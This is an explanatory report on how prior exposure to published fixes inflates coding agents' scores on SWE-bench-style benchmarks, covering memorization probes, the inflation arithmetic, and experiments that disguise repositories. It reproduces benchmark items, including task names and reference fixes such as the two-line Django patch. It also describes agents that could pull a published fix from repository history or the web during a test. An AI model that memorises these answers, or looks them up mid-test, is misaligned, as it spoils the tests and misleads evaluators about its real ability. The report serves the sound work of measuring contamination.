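# Coding agents on unfamiliar tasks, and how prior exposure to solutions inflates their benchmark scores

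## What coding agents are tested on, and how prior exposure changes a score

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on software. It runs shell commands, edits files and sometimes browses the web until it declares its task finished. Companies that build coding agents and outside groups that test them mostly report an agent's ability as its score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of automatically graded tasks. The best-known benchmarks take their tasks from public software projects, whose contributors fixed the bugs years ago and published the fixes. An agent may therefore have seen the answer before the test, or may find it during the test. Either can raise its score above what it would achieve on problems with no published answer.

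### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the task itself. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a plain message and no tool call.

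A single task can take hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, so the prompt keeps growing. Before the prompt reaches the context window, which is the most text the model can handle in one call, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

Evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The harness can change the score considerably. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 when it ran in a custom harness, and from 23% to 33.2% for GPT-4o between two public harnesses. The harness also determines what information the agent can access. An agent with a web search tool can look up a published fix, while the same model without that tool has to rely on its training and the files it is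 given.

### One task, from issue to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard format for testing coding agents. It starts from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their repositories (a project's files together with the record of every change). Users report bugs and request features in "issues". A contributor with a solution submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and the maintainers merge it if they accept it.

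Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

One task, django__django-11451, began with a complaint about the login code in Django, a framework for building websites. Django's `authenticate()` function takes a username and a password, looks up the user in the database and checks the password. When a visitor logs in by some other method, both values can be empty. Augustin explained in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that the function still queried the database for a user with no name and then ran the password hasher, which takes a lot of computation.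 Augustin suggested that the function should return immediately if either value was missing.

Augustin wrote the fix himself. His ticket's change history links it to pull request 11451, whose number appears in the task's name. Mailing-list messages about the ticket date from June 2019, more than four years before SWE-bench appeared. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the reference fix, the human-written change that originally solved the task. The fix adds two lines to one file: the condition `if username is None or password is None:` and, under it, `return`.

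The agent receives the repository as it stood before the fix, along with the issue's title, body, and any comments posted before the pull request's first commit. Jimenez and colleagues chose this cutoff so that later discussion would not give away the solution. The agent sees neither the reference fix nor the tests that will grade its work. In a typical attempt at this task, the agent would search the code for `authenticate`, open the file, insert a check, perhaps run Django's existing tests, and stop.

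Grading then uses two groups of hidden tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) defines as follows:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is in place. They check that the agent has solved the issue.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the reference fix. They check that the agent has not broken anything else.

Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of Django's login tests from a later release, has an example of each kind of check. One test calls `authenticate()` with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password, and checks that no call queries the database or runs the hasher. The old code fails this test, and the two-line fix passes it. Another test requires the hasher to run exactly once whether or not the username exists, because an attacker could use a difference in response time to learn which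 usernames are real. An agent that added the two-line check but also deleted the hasher call for unknown usernames would pass the first test but fail the second.

A solution passes only if it passes every test in both groups. The benchmark score, called the pass rate, is the share of tasks the agent passes. The agent's code can still pass if it looks quite different from the reference fix. Augustin's ticket is relatively easy. In SWE-bench, the average reference fix edits about 33 lines in a codebase of about 438,000, and the average task has about 120 tests.

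The ticket is also easy because it contains its own answer. Brand and Denain report that other researchers call this a "solution leak" and count it as a flaw in the benchmark. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often propose a fix. Their view seems right here, since a hint in the issue text helps every agent equally, whatever its training. It makes the task easier without giving any agent an advantage from prior exposure.

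Three benchmarks in this format recur throughout the literature. SWE-bench (2023), which has the 2,294 tasks just described, was meant to replace short, self-contained programming exercises with real maintenance work. The best model at its release, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a subset of 500 tasks. To create it, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid solutions. It was the standard benchmark until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in early 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a separate benchmark from the company Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with longer fixes (107 lines on average) and measures against contamination. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check later for overfitting, and 276 come from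 the private code of startups.

### Training contamination and runtime contamination

Prior exposure is any contact with a task, its solution or something closely similar that helps the agent beyond what it works out for itself. It happens in two ways, and testers can do much more about one than the other.

Training contamination is prior exposure through a model's training data. It can happen even if that data does not include the benchmark. The two lines from 2019 appear in the pull request and, after the merge, in Django's code. The same condition is in the ticket's text, so a model may have learned them from any of these sources. When OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.2 the task's name and part of the issue's title, the model produced the condition word for word, along with the correct file and function.

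OpenAI describes this output as the exact reference fix, which slightly overstates the match. GPT-5.2 put the two lines at the top of the function. In the reference fix, they come after a step that looks for the username under another field name, because some websites identify users by email address. With the check at the top, a call that supplied an email address and a password would return without looking up the user, and the test file in Debian's copy includes a test for that case. A model can therefore remember a fix and still fail the task with it, although GPT-5.2 had labeled its answer a best guess, and an agent working in the real repository could run the tests and move the lines.

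Runtime contamination occurs when an agent uses its tools to find the published answer during the test. It can search the web for the issue's title, or it may find the answer in the repository, since version control stores a project's later history alongside its current files. Jimenez and colleagues copied the original repositories with their full history, including branches and tags. If a tester gives an agent one of these copies without removing the later commits, one command can bring up the 2019 commit that fixed the ticket.

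Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the group closes these routes. Its agents work in a simple loop with a shell and file-editing tools, inside a container with no network access. Epoch AI deletes all repository history later than the original issue and sets a generous cap on the amount of text each attempt may use. This sealed environment keeps the agent from reaching the published solution, but it does not reduce training contamination.

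### What "out of distribution" means

Researchers often use out-of-distribution tasks to measure how agents perform without prior exposure. A task is out of distribution if it departs from the general pattern of the training examples, which is called the distribution. For coding agents, the term is meaningful only if it's clear how the task differs. The bug may have appeared after the developers collected the training data, or the repository, programming language, or environment in which the agent acts may be new. The kind of goal may also be new, such as proving a new mathematical result when training consisted of repairing bugs. A task can be new in one of these ways and ordinary in the rest.

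Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, so claims about distribution usually rest on inference. Brand and Denain observe that Django supplies nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and that half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier. They also note that anyone training a model can use public collections of GitHub code and issues. They conclude that models have very likely trained on these projects. This is a strong inference, but it does not establish that a particular model saw a particular fix.

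Deng and colleagues drew the public and held-out tasks of SWE-Bench Pro from projects under copyleft licenses, which require anyone who redistributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They expect AI companies to keep such code out of training for legal reasons, but nobody can tell from a license whether companies do. When OpenAI probed models for memory of SWE-Bench Pro, it found some contamination, though it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

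Much confusion comes from treating "new" and "unfamiliar" as the same property. A fresh task is one created after the model's training data was collected. An unfamiliar task is one whose setting was scarce in that data. The two vary independently:

| | Familiar setting | Unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh task** | A bug reported in Django last week. Training cannot have included the fix, but it probably included most of the surrounding code. | A new exercise in an obscure programming language. Training offered neither the answer nor much practice. |
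| **Old task** | Augustin's ticket of 2019. Training probably included both the code and the fix. | A puzzle in an obscure language, with a solution that has been online for years. Training offered little practice but may have included the answer. |

A high score on last week's Django bugs shows that the agent can fix bugs without having memorized the fixes. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can handle a company's private code. An old puzzle can still be contaminated, even if being in an obscure language makes it look like a severe test.

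In tests with models available in September 2025, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and 15.7% on tasks from startups' private code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the loss of prior exposure, because the startups' repositories were also unfamiliar and the work in them may have been harder. Deng and colleagues themselves point to the difficulty of navigating enterprise code.

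### The arithmetic of inflation

Inflation is the observed pass rate minus the pass rate the same agent would have had without exposure. Let *e* be the share of tasks on which the agent had prior exposure, *p1* its pass rate on those tasks with the exposure, and *p0* the pass rate it would have had on the same tasks without it. Let *q* be its pass rate on the remaining tasks. Then:

observed score = *e* × *p1* + (1 − *e*) × *q*

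score without exposure = *e* × *p0* + (1 − *e*) × *q*

The terms with *q* are identical, so they disappear when the second line is subtracted from the first:

**inflation = *e* × (*p1* − *p0*)**

In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the agent has had prior exposure to 40 of them. It passes 38 of those 40 and would have passed 28 without the exposure. So *e* is 0.40, *p1* is 0.95, *p0* is 0.70, and the inflation is 0.40 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If the agent also passes 36 of the other 60 tasks, its published score is 74%, and its score without exposure would have been 64%.

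In this example, comparing the agent's scores on exposed and unexposed tasks would overstate the inflation, because the exposed tasks were easier to begin with. The agent would have passed 70% of them without prior exposure. It scored 95% on the exposed tasks and 60% on the others, so the comparison would put the inflation at 0.40 × 0.35, or 14 points. Exposure and difficulty could plausibly be linked in real benchmarks too, since famous projects and much-discussed bugs leave more copies on the internet and may also be easier or harder than the average task.

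Proof of exposure is therefore not proof of inflation. Suppose the agent in the example would have passed 38 of the 40 exposed tasks without having seen the fixes. Its memory of them would be just as good, but the inflation would be zero.

Prior exposure raises scores most on tasks that an unaided agent has almost no chance of solving. OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified describes one such task from the original SWE-bench, drawn from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reports that the code ignores a certain setting, but the hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording the developers chose while discussing the pull request. The issue never mentions a warning. For a task like this *p0* is close to zero, and an agent that passes has most likely seen the answer before.

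The quantity *p0* is the hardest in the formula to obtain because it describes how a model would have performed if it had not seen the fixes. Measuring it directly would require training a second copy of the model with a few hundred bug fixes left out, which developers do not do for large models. The share *e* is also uncertain, since a model may have seen a fix but be unable to recite it on request.

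Runtime contamination is easier to measure, because a tester can run the same model on the same tasks in a sealed environment and compare the scores. But an agent without a network connection loses access to documentation as well as to published answers. For training contamination, researchers have to approximate *p0* by disguising a task so that memory of the original helps less, or by substituting tasks too recent for the model to have seen. A disguise can make a task harder to understand, and recent tasks may differ in difficulty from old ones, so researchers have to check for these other explanations before counting a fall in the score as inflation.

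## Recall of solutions seen in training

A sealed environment keeps an agent from looking up the published fix, but the model may have already memorized it in training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro with a stricter test protocol, lists memorization among its limitations because the public repositories and their fixes are older than the models under test. Researchers have looked for memorization mainly by asking models about benchmark tasks without giving them the repository, but also by comparing agents' finished solutions with the reference fixes.

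### How a fix enters the training data

A bug fix in a popular project appears in several places. The corrected code is in the repository and in later versions of the library. The issue and the pull request contain the discussion and sometimes earlier drafts of the fix. Release notes name new functions and parameters. Since 2023, copies of SWE-bench have also included the issue, the reference fix and the tests together under a task name such as django__django-11451.

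*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) notes that GitHub repositories feature prominently in the training data of Meta's LLaMA and Google's PaLM. StarCoder, an open model for code, has searchable training data, so outsiders can check it for benchmark tasks. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a search that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of SWE-bench in that data. The search detected duplicates automatically, and experts checked the matches. This method could miss a fix that appears only inside a later version of a library, so the share of tasks with some exposure may be higher.

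Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to make similar text more probable; it does not store these texts as files. The model is more likely to reproduce wording exactly if that wording recurs often in the data. From Augustin's ticket, a model might retain only that Django's login code is in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, or it might also retain the function's name, the idea of returning early when a value is missing, or the two lines themselves. How much each memory helps depends on the task. An agent can find a file path by searching the repository, but not a name that the maintainers invented for the fix.

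### Tests that demand unstated details

Some hidden tests require exactly such a name. For its 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82:

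- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They enforced a detail of the implementation and so rejected many working solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked functionality that the issue does not describe.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

One narrow case comes from pylint, a Python code checker. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. One wide case comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The issue describes one bug, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

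OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure does not describe the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

An agent that has seen the fix can pass hidden tests that rely on details the issue does not spell out. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django__django-14725, the tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. An agent that had not seen the fix could build the same feature, name the parameter something else and fail. In its chain of thought, the text a model produces before it answers, GPT-5.2 wrote of an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It added that the repository was a development version of Django 4.1, so the parameter might not exist yet, and then implemented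 it. OpenAI credits the model with correctly identifying version 4.1. The quoted text is less certain about the version, but it includes the exact parameter name that the tests require.

For a task like this, the pass rate without exposure (*p0* in the inflation formula) is close to zero, and remembering one word can turn a failure into a pass. Recall on this group of tasks could add at most 31/500, or 6.2 percentage points, to GPT-5.2's score, if it explained all 31 solutions and the model would otherwise have failed every one of those tasks. OpenAI publishes the chain of thought for only one of them and does not say how many of the others contain similar signs. Some names can also be guessed, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model might come up with `get_annotation` unaided.

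### Fifteen turns of questioning

To look for recall more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's name, its description, the reference fix and the hidden tests. Over 15 turns per task, it could reword its questions, change the tested model's system prompt, or write the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".

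Because a questioner that has the answer can easily give it away, OpenAI had a second judge check each "strong" case for leaks from GPT-5. People also reviewed the three transcripts that OpenAI published, one for each model. In the GPT-5.2 transcript, the model produces the two-line condition from Augustin's ticket.

The Gemini transcript is the most convincing evidence of recall. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the task's name, django__django-11099, and asked for the full task text and the fix. Gemini described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and produced a patch that replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of a search pattern in two places. It also gave the correct line numbers, which can't be worked out from the task name.

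The Claude transcript is weaker evidence. GPT-5 named a task from the astronomy library Astropy, described the change in general terms and asked for the affected code. Claude quoted a comment and the lines beneath it word for word. But the reference fix deletes those lines, so an agent working on the task could have read them in the repository. The transcript shows that Claude had memorized part of Astropy. It is less clear that Claude had memorized the fix, since GPT-5 had already explained what the change did.

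OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. Its post doesn't report how many tasks reached any grade of contamination for any model, so the transcripts show that the exposed share *e* is above zero but not how large it is. They also can't be used to rank the three companies, because OpenAI acknowledges that the models probably differ in general ability.

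### Knowing the library or knowing the fix

Much of what looks like recall could be legitimate knowledge of a popular library, such as an experienced Django developer's knowledge of where the login code is. Liang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by giving models the same questions about several sets of tasks.

Researchers gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a repository's name and the text of an issue, but no files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted if it exactly matched a path in the reference fix. In another test, they showed a model the issue and the file, removed every function that the fix changes, and asked the model to write those functions. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's output also appeared in the fixed code. Tokens are words, parts of words or symbols.

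| Source of the tasks | Models' accuracy in naming the file | Highest overlap with the fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues in the same repositories | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python repositories | below 53% | 13.9% |

In 27% of the Verified tasks, the issue text mentions a file path or an import statement that could reveal the answer. Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison without these tasks and found the same pattern.

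Most of the models' ability to name the right file seems to come from knowing the repository rather than recalling the solution, because accuracy falls by only 8 to 10 points between the benchmark's own tasks and newer issues in the same repositories. The comparison is imperfect, since the newer issues mostly appeared after SWE-bench was compiled but not necessarily after the models were trained. Accuracy falls further on other repositories, such as NumPy and pandas. Liang and colleagues attribute this larger drop to overfitting to SWE-bench's 12 projects. Some of the other repositories may also have layouts that are harder to guess, and the published checks on repository size and issue length do not cover them.

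An agent's knowledge of Django is a useful skill for helping people who work with Django. It would help just as much with a new Django bug, so it is not inflation as the formula defines it, though it may be of little use in a company's private code.

The results of the function test are harder to explain by familiarity with the library. On newer issues in the same repositories, the overlap was about the same as on RefactorBench, a separate set of code-restructuring tasks, where it reached 18.1%. The extra overlap on the benchmark's own tasks therefore suggests memorization of those particular functions. However, a fix often leaves most of a function unchanged, so some of the matching text is probably old code that an agent would find in the repository anyway.

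Prathifkumar and colleagues found a much wider gap in file naming, but part of it comes from how they scored the answers. They asked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 to list the files that a fix would change, again from the issue text alone. Both models named every changed file in about 64% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, which covers other popular projects, and 8% to 19% of recent tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark.

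When naming one correct file was enough, Claude 3.5 scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 43% on BeetleBox. Its SWE-bench Verified score was less than twice its BeetleBox score on this measure, compared with more than five times when it had to list every file. The difference is probably because BeetleBox fixes touch more files, which makes a complete list harder to produce regardless of what the model remembers.

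Prathifkumar and colleagues also ran a version in which the models saw a list of the repository's files. Claude 3.5 then named at least one correct file for 84% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 87% of the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025. The figure was 74% for the September 2025 tasks, but there were only 50 of them. A coding agent can always list the files, so a memorized path may save it some searching without changing whether it solves the task.

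### From file names to exact patches

Reproducing exact wording is better evidence of recall than reproducing a file path, since general knowledge rarely produces exact wording. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, Liang and colleagues gave models the lines just before the changed code and checked whether they continued with the lines of the reference fix. The share of tasks with at least one exact match was lowest for OpenAI's o3-mini, at 11.7%. Among Anthropic's models, it rose with each version, from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, the highest of any model tested. But a match can be as short as a line or two, and they ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so the results do not show how often a model would produce an exact match by ordinary prediction on code it had never seen.

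Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, used human judges to measure several degrees of recall at once. They split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into small pieces of information, ordered from broad to specific. A model first received the task's name and a few pieces. After each round, the judges looked for correct, task-specific details that the prompt had not supplied, and then either revealed more of the issue or asked for more concrete evidence. They placed each task in one of four categories:

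- no valid recall
- recall of an affected file or symbol (the name of a function, class or variable)
- recall of the logic of the repair
- recall of actual patch content, changed lines or details of the tests

Every model tested gave some evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and reached the patch-or-test category on more than 18%. Unlike GPT-5 in OpenAI's study, the questioners revealed only the issue text, so they were less likely to leak the fix.

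The 18% is stronger evidence of recall than the 65%. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with tasks that the models could not have seen. Naming an affected file counts toward the 65%, and the models that Liang and colleagues tested could name the right file for half or more of the newer issues. Some of the 65% therefore probably comes from inference based on the issue text and knowledge of the library. The 18% depends on details that are much harder to infer, and it falls within the range that Liang and colleagues found for exact continuation. This suggests that the models could reproduce part of the fix for roughly one Verified task in five, although the models and methods differ too much for this to be a precise estimate of *e*. Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories to measure the effect on scores.

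### Whether agents use what they can recall

All these experiments except the `edit_only` case show what a model can produce from memory when asked. An agent working in a repository may never use that memory, or may solve the task just as well without it. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *E2E-SWE* by measuring overlap in code that agents wrote during ordinary work.

In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, an agent starts with an empty folder and a written specification and has to build a complete program without network access. Engineers wrote the specifications and hidden tests from scratch with the help of a language model, but each of the 186 tasks corresponds to a public GitHub project. The researchers divided each agent's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated the share of these that also occurs in the original project. For eight of the 13 models,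 this share did not exceed 50% on any task, so independent work seems to produce that much overlap very rarely.

Three of Anthropic's models exceeded 50% overlap far more often: Claude Fable 5 on 30 tasks, Opus 5 on 25 and Opus 4.8 on 24. Their highest overlap on a single task was about 98%. Nobody had asked them to recall anything, so at least some models evidently draw on recall during normal problem solving.

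Recall helped the models less than one might expect. Fable 5's pass rate was 0.6 points lower on the high-overlap tasks than on the remaining tasks, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. With about 25 tasks in the high-overlap group, chance can easily move the rate by 9 points. Even if recall caused the whole difference for Opus 5, it would have added about 1.3 points to the model's overall score by the inflation formula (25/186 × 9.6). This calculation assumes that the high-overlap tasks were otherwise as hard as the rest, which Ding and colleagues did not test.

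The result may not carry over to SWE-bench. Ding and colleagues' hidden tests follow a new specification, so a program copied from memory can fail them. In SWE-bench, the hidden tests come from the same pull request as the fix, so an agent that reproduces the fix exactly will pass, even when the tests check for something the issue never mentions.

### Signs of recall in finished solutions

Other benchmark builders compare passing solutions with the reference fixes and treat a close match as a warning. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this for tasks in which agents restructure code or write tests. It used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines two patches share divided by the number of distinct lines added across both. Scores range from 0 for patches with nothing in common to 1 for identical patches.

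Passing solutions on the restructuring tasks averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, the agents' averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that agents were writing their own solutions, but note that this does not rule out contamination. The conclusion seems sound for test writing, because two people who tested the same code could well share more than a tenth of their lines.

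The restructuring figures are less clear. Raghavendra and colleagues describe them as showing that a third to a half of the added lines are shared. For patches of equal length, the shared portion of each would be larger, about half to two thirds, because the measure divides by the combined lines of both patches. This overlap doesn't necessarily indicate recall, since restructuring moves existing code around and independent solutions will add many of the same lines. But the average could still include some exact copies. If a quarter of the solutions matched the reference exactly and the rest scored 0.35, the average would be 0.51.

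*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for debugging distributed systems, applied a looser version of the check. Of 204 passing patches, 160 shared at least one line with the original fix and 44 shared none. A single shared line is weak evidence of recall, and the paper acknowledges that overlap cannot establish whether a patch was recalled. Comparing text also misses recalled ideas. A solution to the Django task could differ from the reference fix in almost every line and still pass because the agent remembered the name `edit_only`.

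Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, compares a model's solutions with each other as well as with the reference fix. The model attempts the same task in several separate sessions, with no shared history. Song assumes that a memorized solution will come back the same each time, whereas a solution worked out afresh will vary. The contamination score is

**score = 0.5 × *g* + 0.3 × *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *σ*)**

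where *g* is the average similarity between the attempts and the reference fix, *s* is the average similarity among the attempts, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the similarity to the fix. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

Song ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On Augustin's ticket, all five answers were identical and matched the reference fix, for the maximum score of 1. The username task that Gemini had recited for OpenAI scored 0.956. Claude answered both in about five seconds without visible reasoning, and its patches passed the tests although it had not seen the repository. On the Astropy task, it produced five different solutions and scored 0.509. Song takes this as evidence that OpenAI's finding for Claude Opus 4.5 does not hold for the later version. The result also fits the simpler explanation that the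 earlier model had memorized Astropy's old code but not the fix.

The method's weak point is its assumption that identical answers come from memory. Song set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable continuation at each step, so an easy task with a short answer may produce the same text every time. The two clearest cases have tiny fixes, and Augustin's ticket contains the solution. Most agents fail the three comparison tasks. The method might therefore be separating short, easy fixes from long, difficult ones. A model does need some memory of the file to pass without the repository, but it could combine that memory with the hint in the ticket. Easy bugs from after the model's training would make a better comparison. Song acknowledges the small sample and the use of a single model. The method would also miss a case like `edit_only` if the code around the same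 remembered name varied between sessions.

Comparing results on older and newer tasks can reveal contamination only if some of the tasks are newer than the training data. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite a finding that 94% of SWE-bench issues predate the training cutoffs of the most common models, so nearly all of them could have been exposed. Some researchers still see little cause for concern because agents do no better on older tasks. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) repeats this argument from the original SWE-bench paper, which found no link between a task's date and its difficulty. But the best model of 2023 solved under 2% of the tasks, so there were almost no successes to compare. *DDBench* also found almost no relation between the date of a fix and the pass rate, with a rank correlation of −0.109 on a scale from −1 to 1.

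Anthropic screens its own results for memorization. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, quotes a footnote from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. According to the footnote, the screens flagged some SWE-bench tasks, and Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when Anthropic excluded them. The post objects that Anthropic still published 64.3% as the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, without identifying the flagged tasks or giving the score without them. The footnote is reasonable evidence that the newer model improved on the older one, but it does not help readers compare the 64.3% with another company's score, because recall may have raised the two by different amounts.

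## How scores change when tasks are disguised or new

Evidence of recall does not show how much recall raises a score. To estimate *p0*, the pass rate without exposure, researchers disguise old tasks, discard tasks the model has probably seen, or collect tasks created after its training. All three methods can change the difficulty of the tasks as well as the model's exposure to them.

### Four changes to a repository

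Chen and colleagues built a tool called SchrodingerRepo, which gives the agent an altered version of a SWE-bench Verified task with the same bug in it. The tool can make four changes, separately or together:

- It rewords the issue. One language model paraphrases the text and drops incidental details, a second checks that every requirement is still there, and an engineer reviews the result.
- It renames the project's files, modules, classes, functions and variables.
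- It reorders the functions and classes within a file, except where Python needs one to come before another.
- It rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way.

To rename a project, the tool splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. Django's `QuerySet`, a class for database queries, can become `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing "Query" can then get "Ledger" too. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same. Software between the agent and the repository replaces the names in everything the agent reads, including the issue, and restores the original names in the agent's commands before running them, so the renaming does not change the files on disk.

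Reordering and rewriting alter the files, so Chen and colleagues ran the tests on each altered repository and kept it only if the PASS_TO_PASS tests still passed and the FAIL_TO_PASS tests still failed. To save computation, they made these two changes only in code that the reference fix touches. Reviewers also compared 100 altered tasks of each kind with the originals and confirmed that both versions gave the agent equivalent information.

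These checks show that the agent still has the same bug to fix, but a disguised repository can be harder to read. A programmer who has never used Django can guess roughly what `QuerySet` is for, while the replacement name `LedgerSuite` is misleading. An agent could therefore score lower on disguised tasks because the names are less informative, as well as because it can no longer rely on memory.

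### The effect on scores and effort

Chen and colleagues tested four models in mini-swe-agent, a simple public harness, and averaged the results over three disguised versions of each task.

| Model | Original | Reworded issue | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
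| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

With all four changes, the pass rate fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect by itself, and for DeepSeek it lowered the pass rate as much as all four changes together. Rewording the issue did not change either GPT model's score, so their scores do not seem to depend on recognizing the exact text of a bug report.

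Gemini's fall of 14.4 points is not comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues, to save money, ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall in their earlier questioning. If the disguise had no effect on the other 200 tasks, Gemini's fall on the whole benchmark would be 8.6 points, about the same as GPT-5.1's.

Disguising the tasks also roughly doubled the number of actions the agents took. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 actions per task to 20, and DeepSeek from 46 to 100. Exploration (moving through folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments) accounted for 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek's. The rest were editing and testing.

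One example is a bug in which Django overwrote a user's own `get_FOO_display()` method. In the original repository, the agent searched for that naming pattern, found the right file immediately and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, where the method's name began with `render_` and ended with `_label`, the agent took 217 actions to submit the same patch. The harness stops an agent after 250 actions, so on other tasks an agent may have run out of actions before reaching a fix it could have made.

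DeepSeek explored more than GPT-5.4-mini to begin with and lost fewer points. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents that explore more can recover the missing context, at a higher cost. Gemini does not fit this pattern well. It took 51 actions per task in the original repositories and still lost the most points, though its tasks were chosen for their signs of recall. The models also differ in many other ways. All four are well behind the current leaders. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified as of September 1, 2026. These results don't show how far a score that high would fall if the tasks were disguised.

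### A control with fresh tasks

Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder by applying it to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that GPT-5.4-mini was unlikely to have seen, because they were created after its release. The model passed 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

This makes it possible to calculate a difference in differences, which is the change on the old tasks minus the change on the fresh tasks. If the disguise has a general cost, it should lower both scores, and the subtraction should remove that cost. For GPT-5.4-mini:

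change on 500 old tasks = 35.6 − 46.8 = −11.2 points

change on 110 fresh tasks = 17.3 − 17.3 = 0 points

**difference in differences = −11.2 − 0 = −11.2 points**

The calculation assumes that any general effect of the disguise would lower scores on both sets by the same number of points. That is doubtful, because the fresh tasks were much harder and the model had fewer successes to lose. On the old tasks, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes when the tasks were disguised. Losing the same proportion of its 19 successes on the fresh tasks would mean four or five tasks, or about 4 points, and chance could hide a loss of that size in a set of 110. The control makes a large general effect unlikely but can't rule out a drop of a few points.

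The effort figures are stronger evidence because they come from every task, including the ones the model failed. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on the old tasks and 8% on the fresh ones. It increased the text the model had to read by 255% on the old tasks and 22% on the fresh ones. The disguise evidently hindered the agent much more on SWE-bench's repositories than on the fresh ones.

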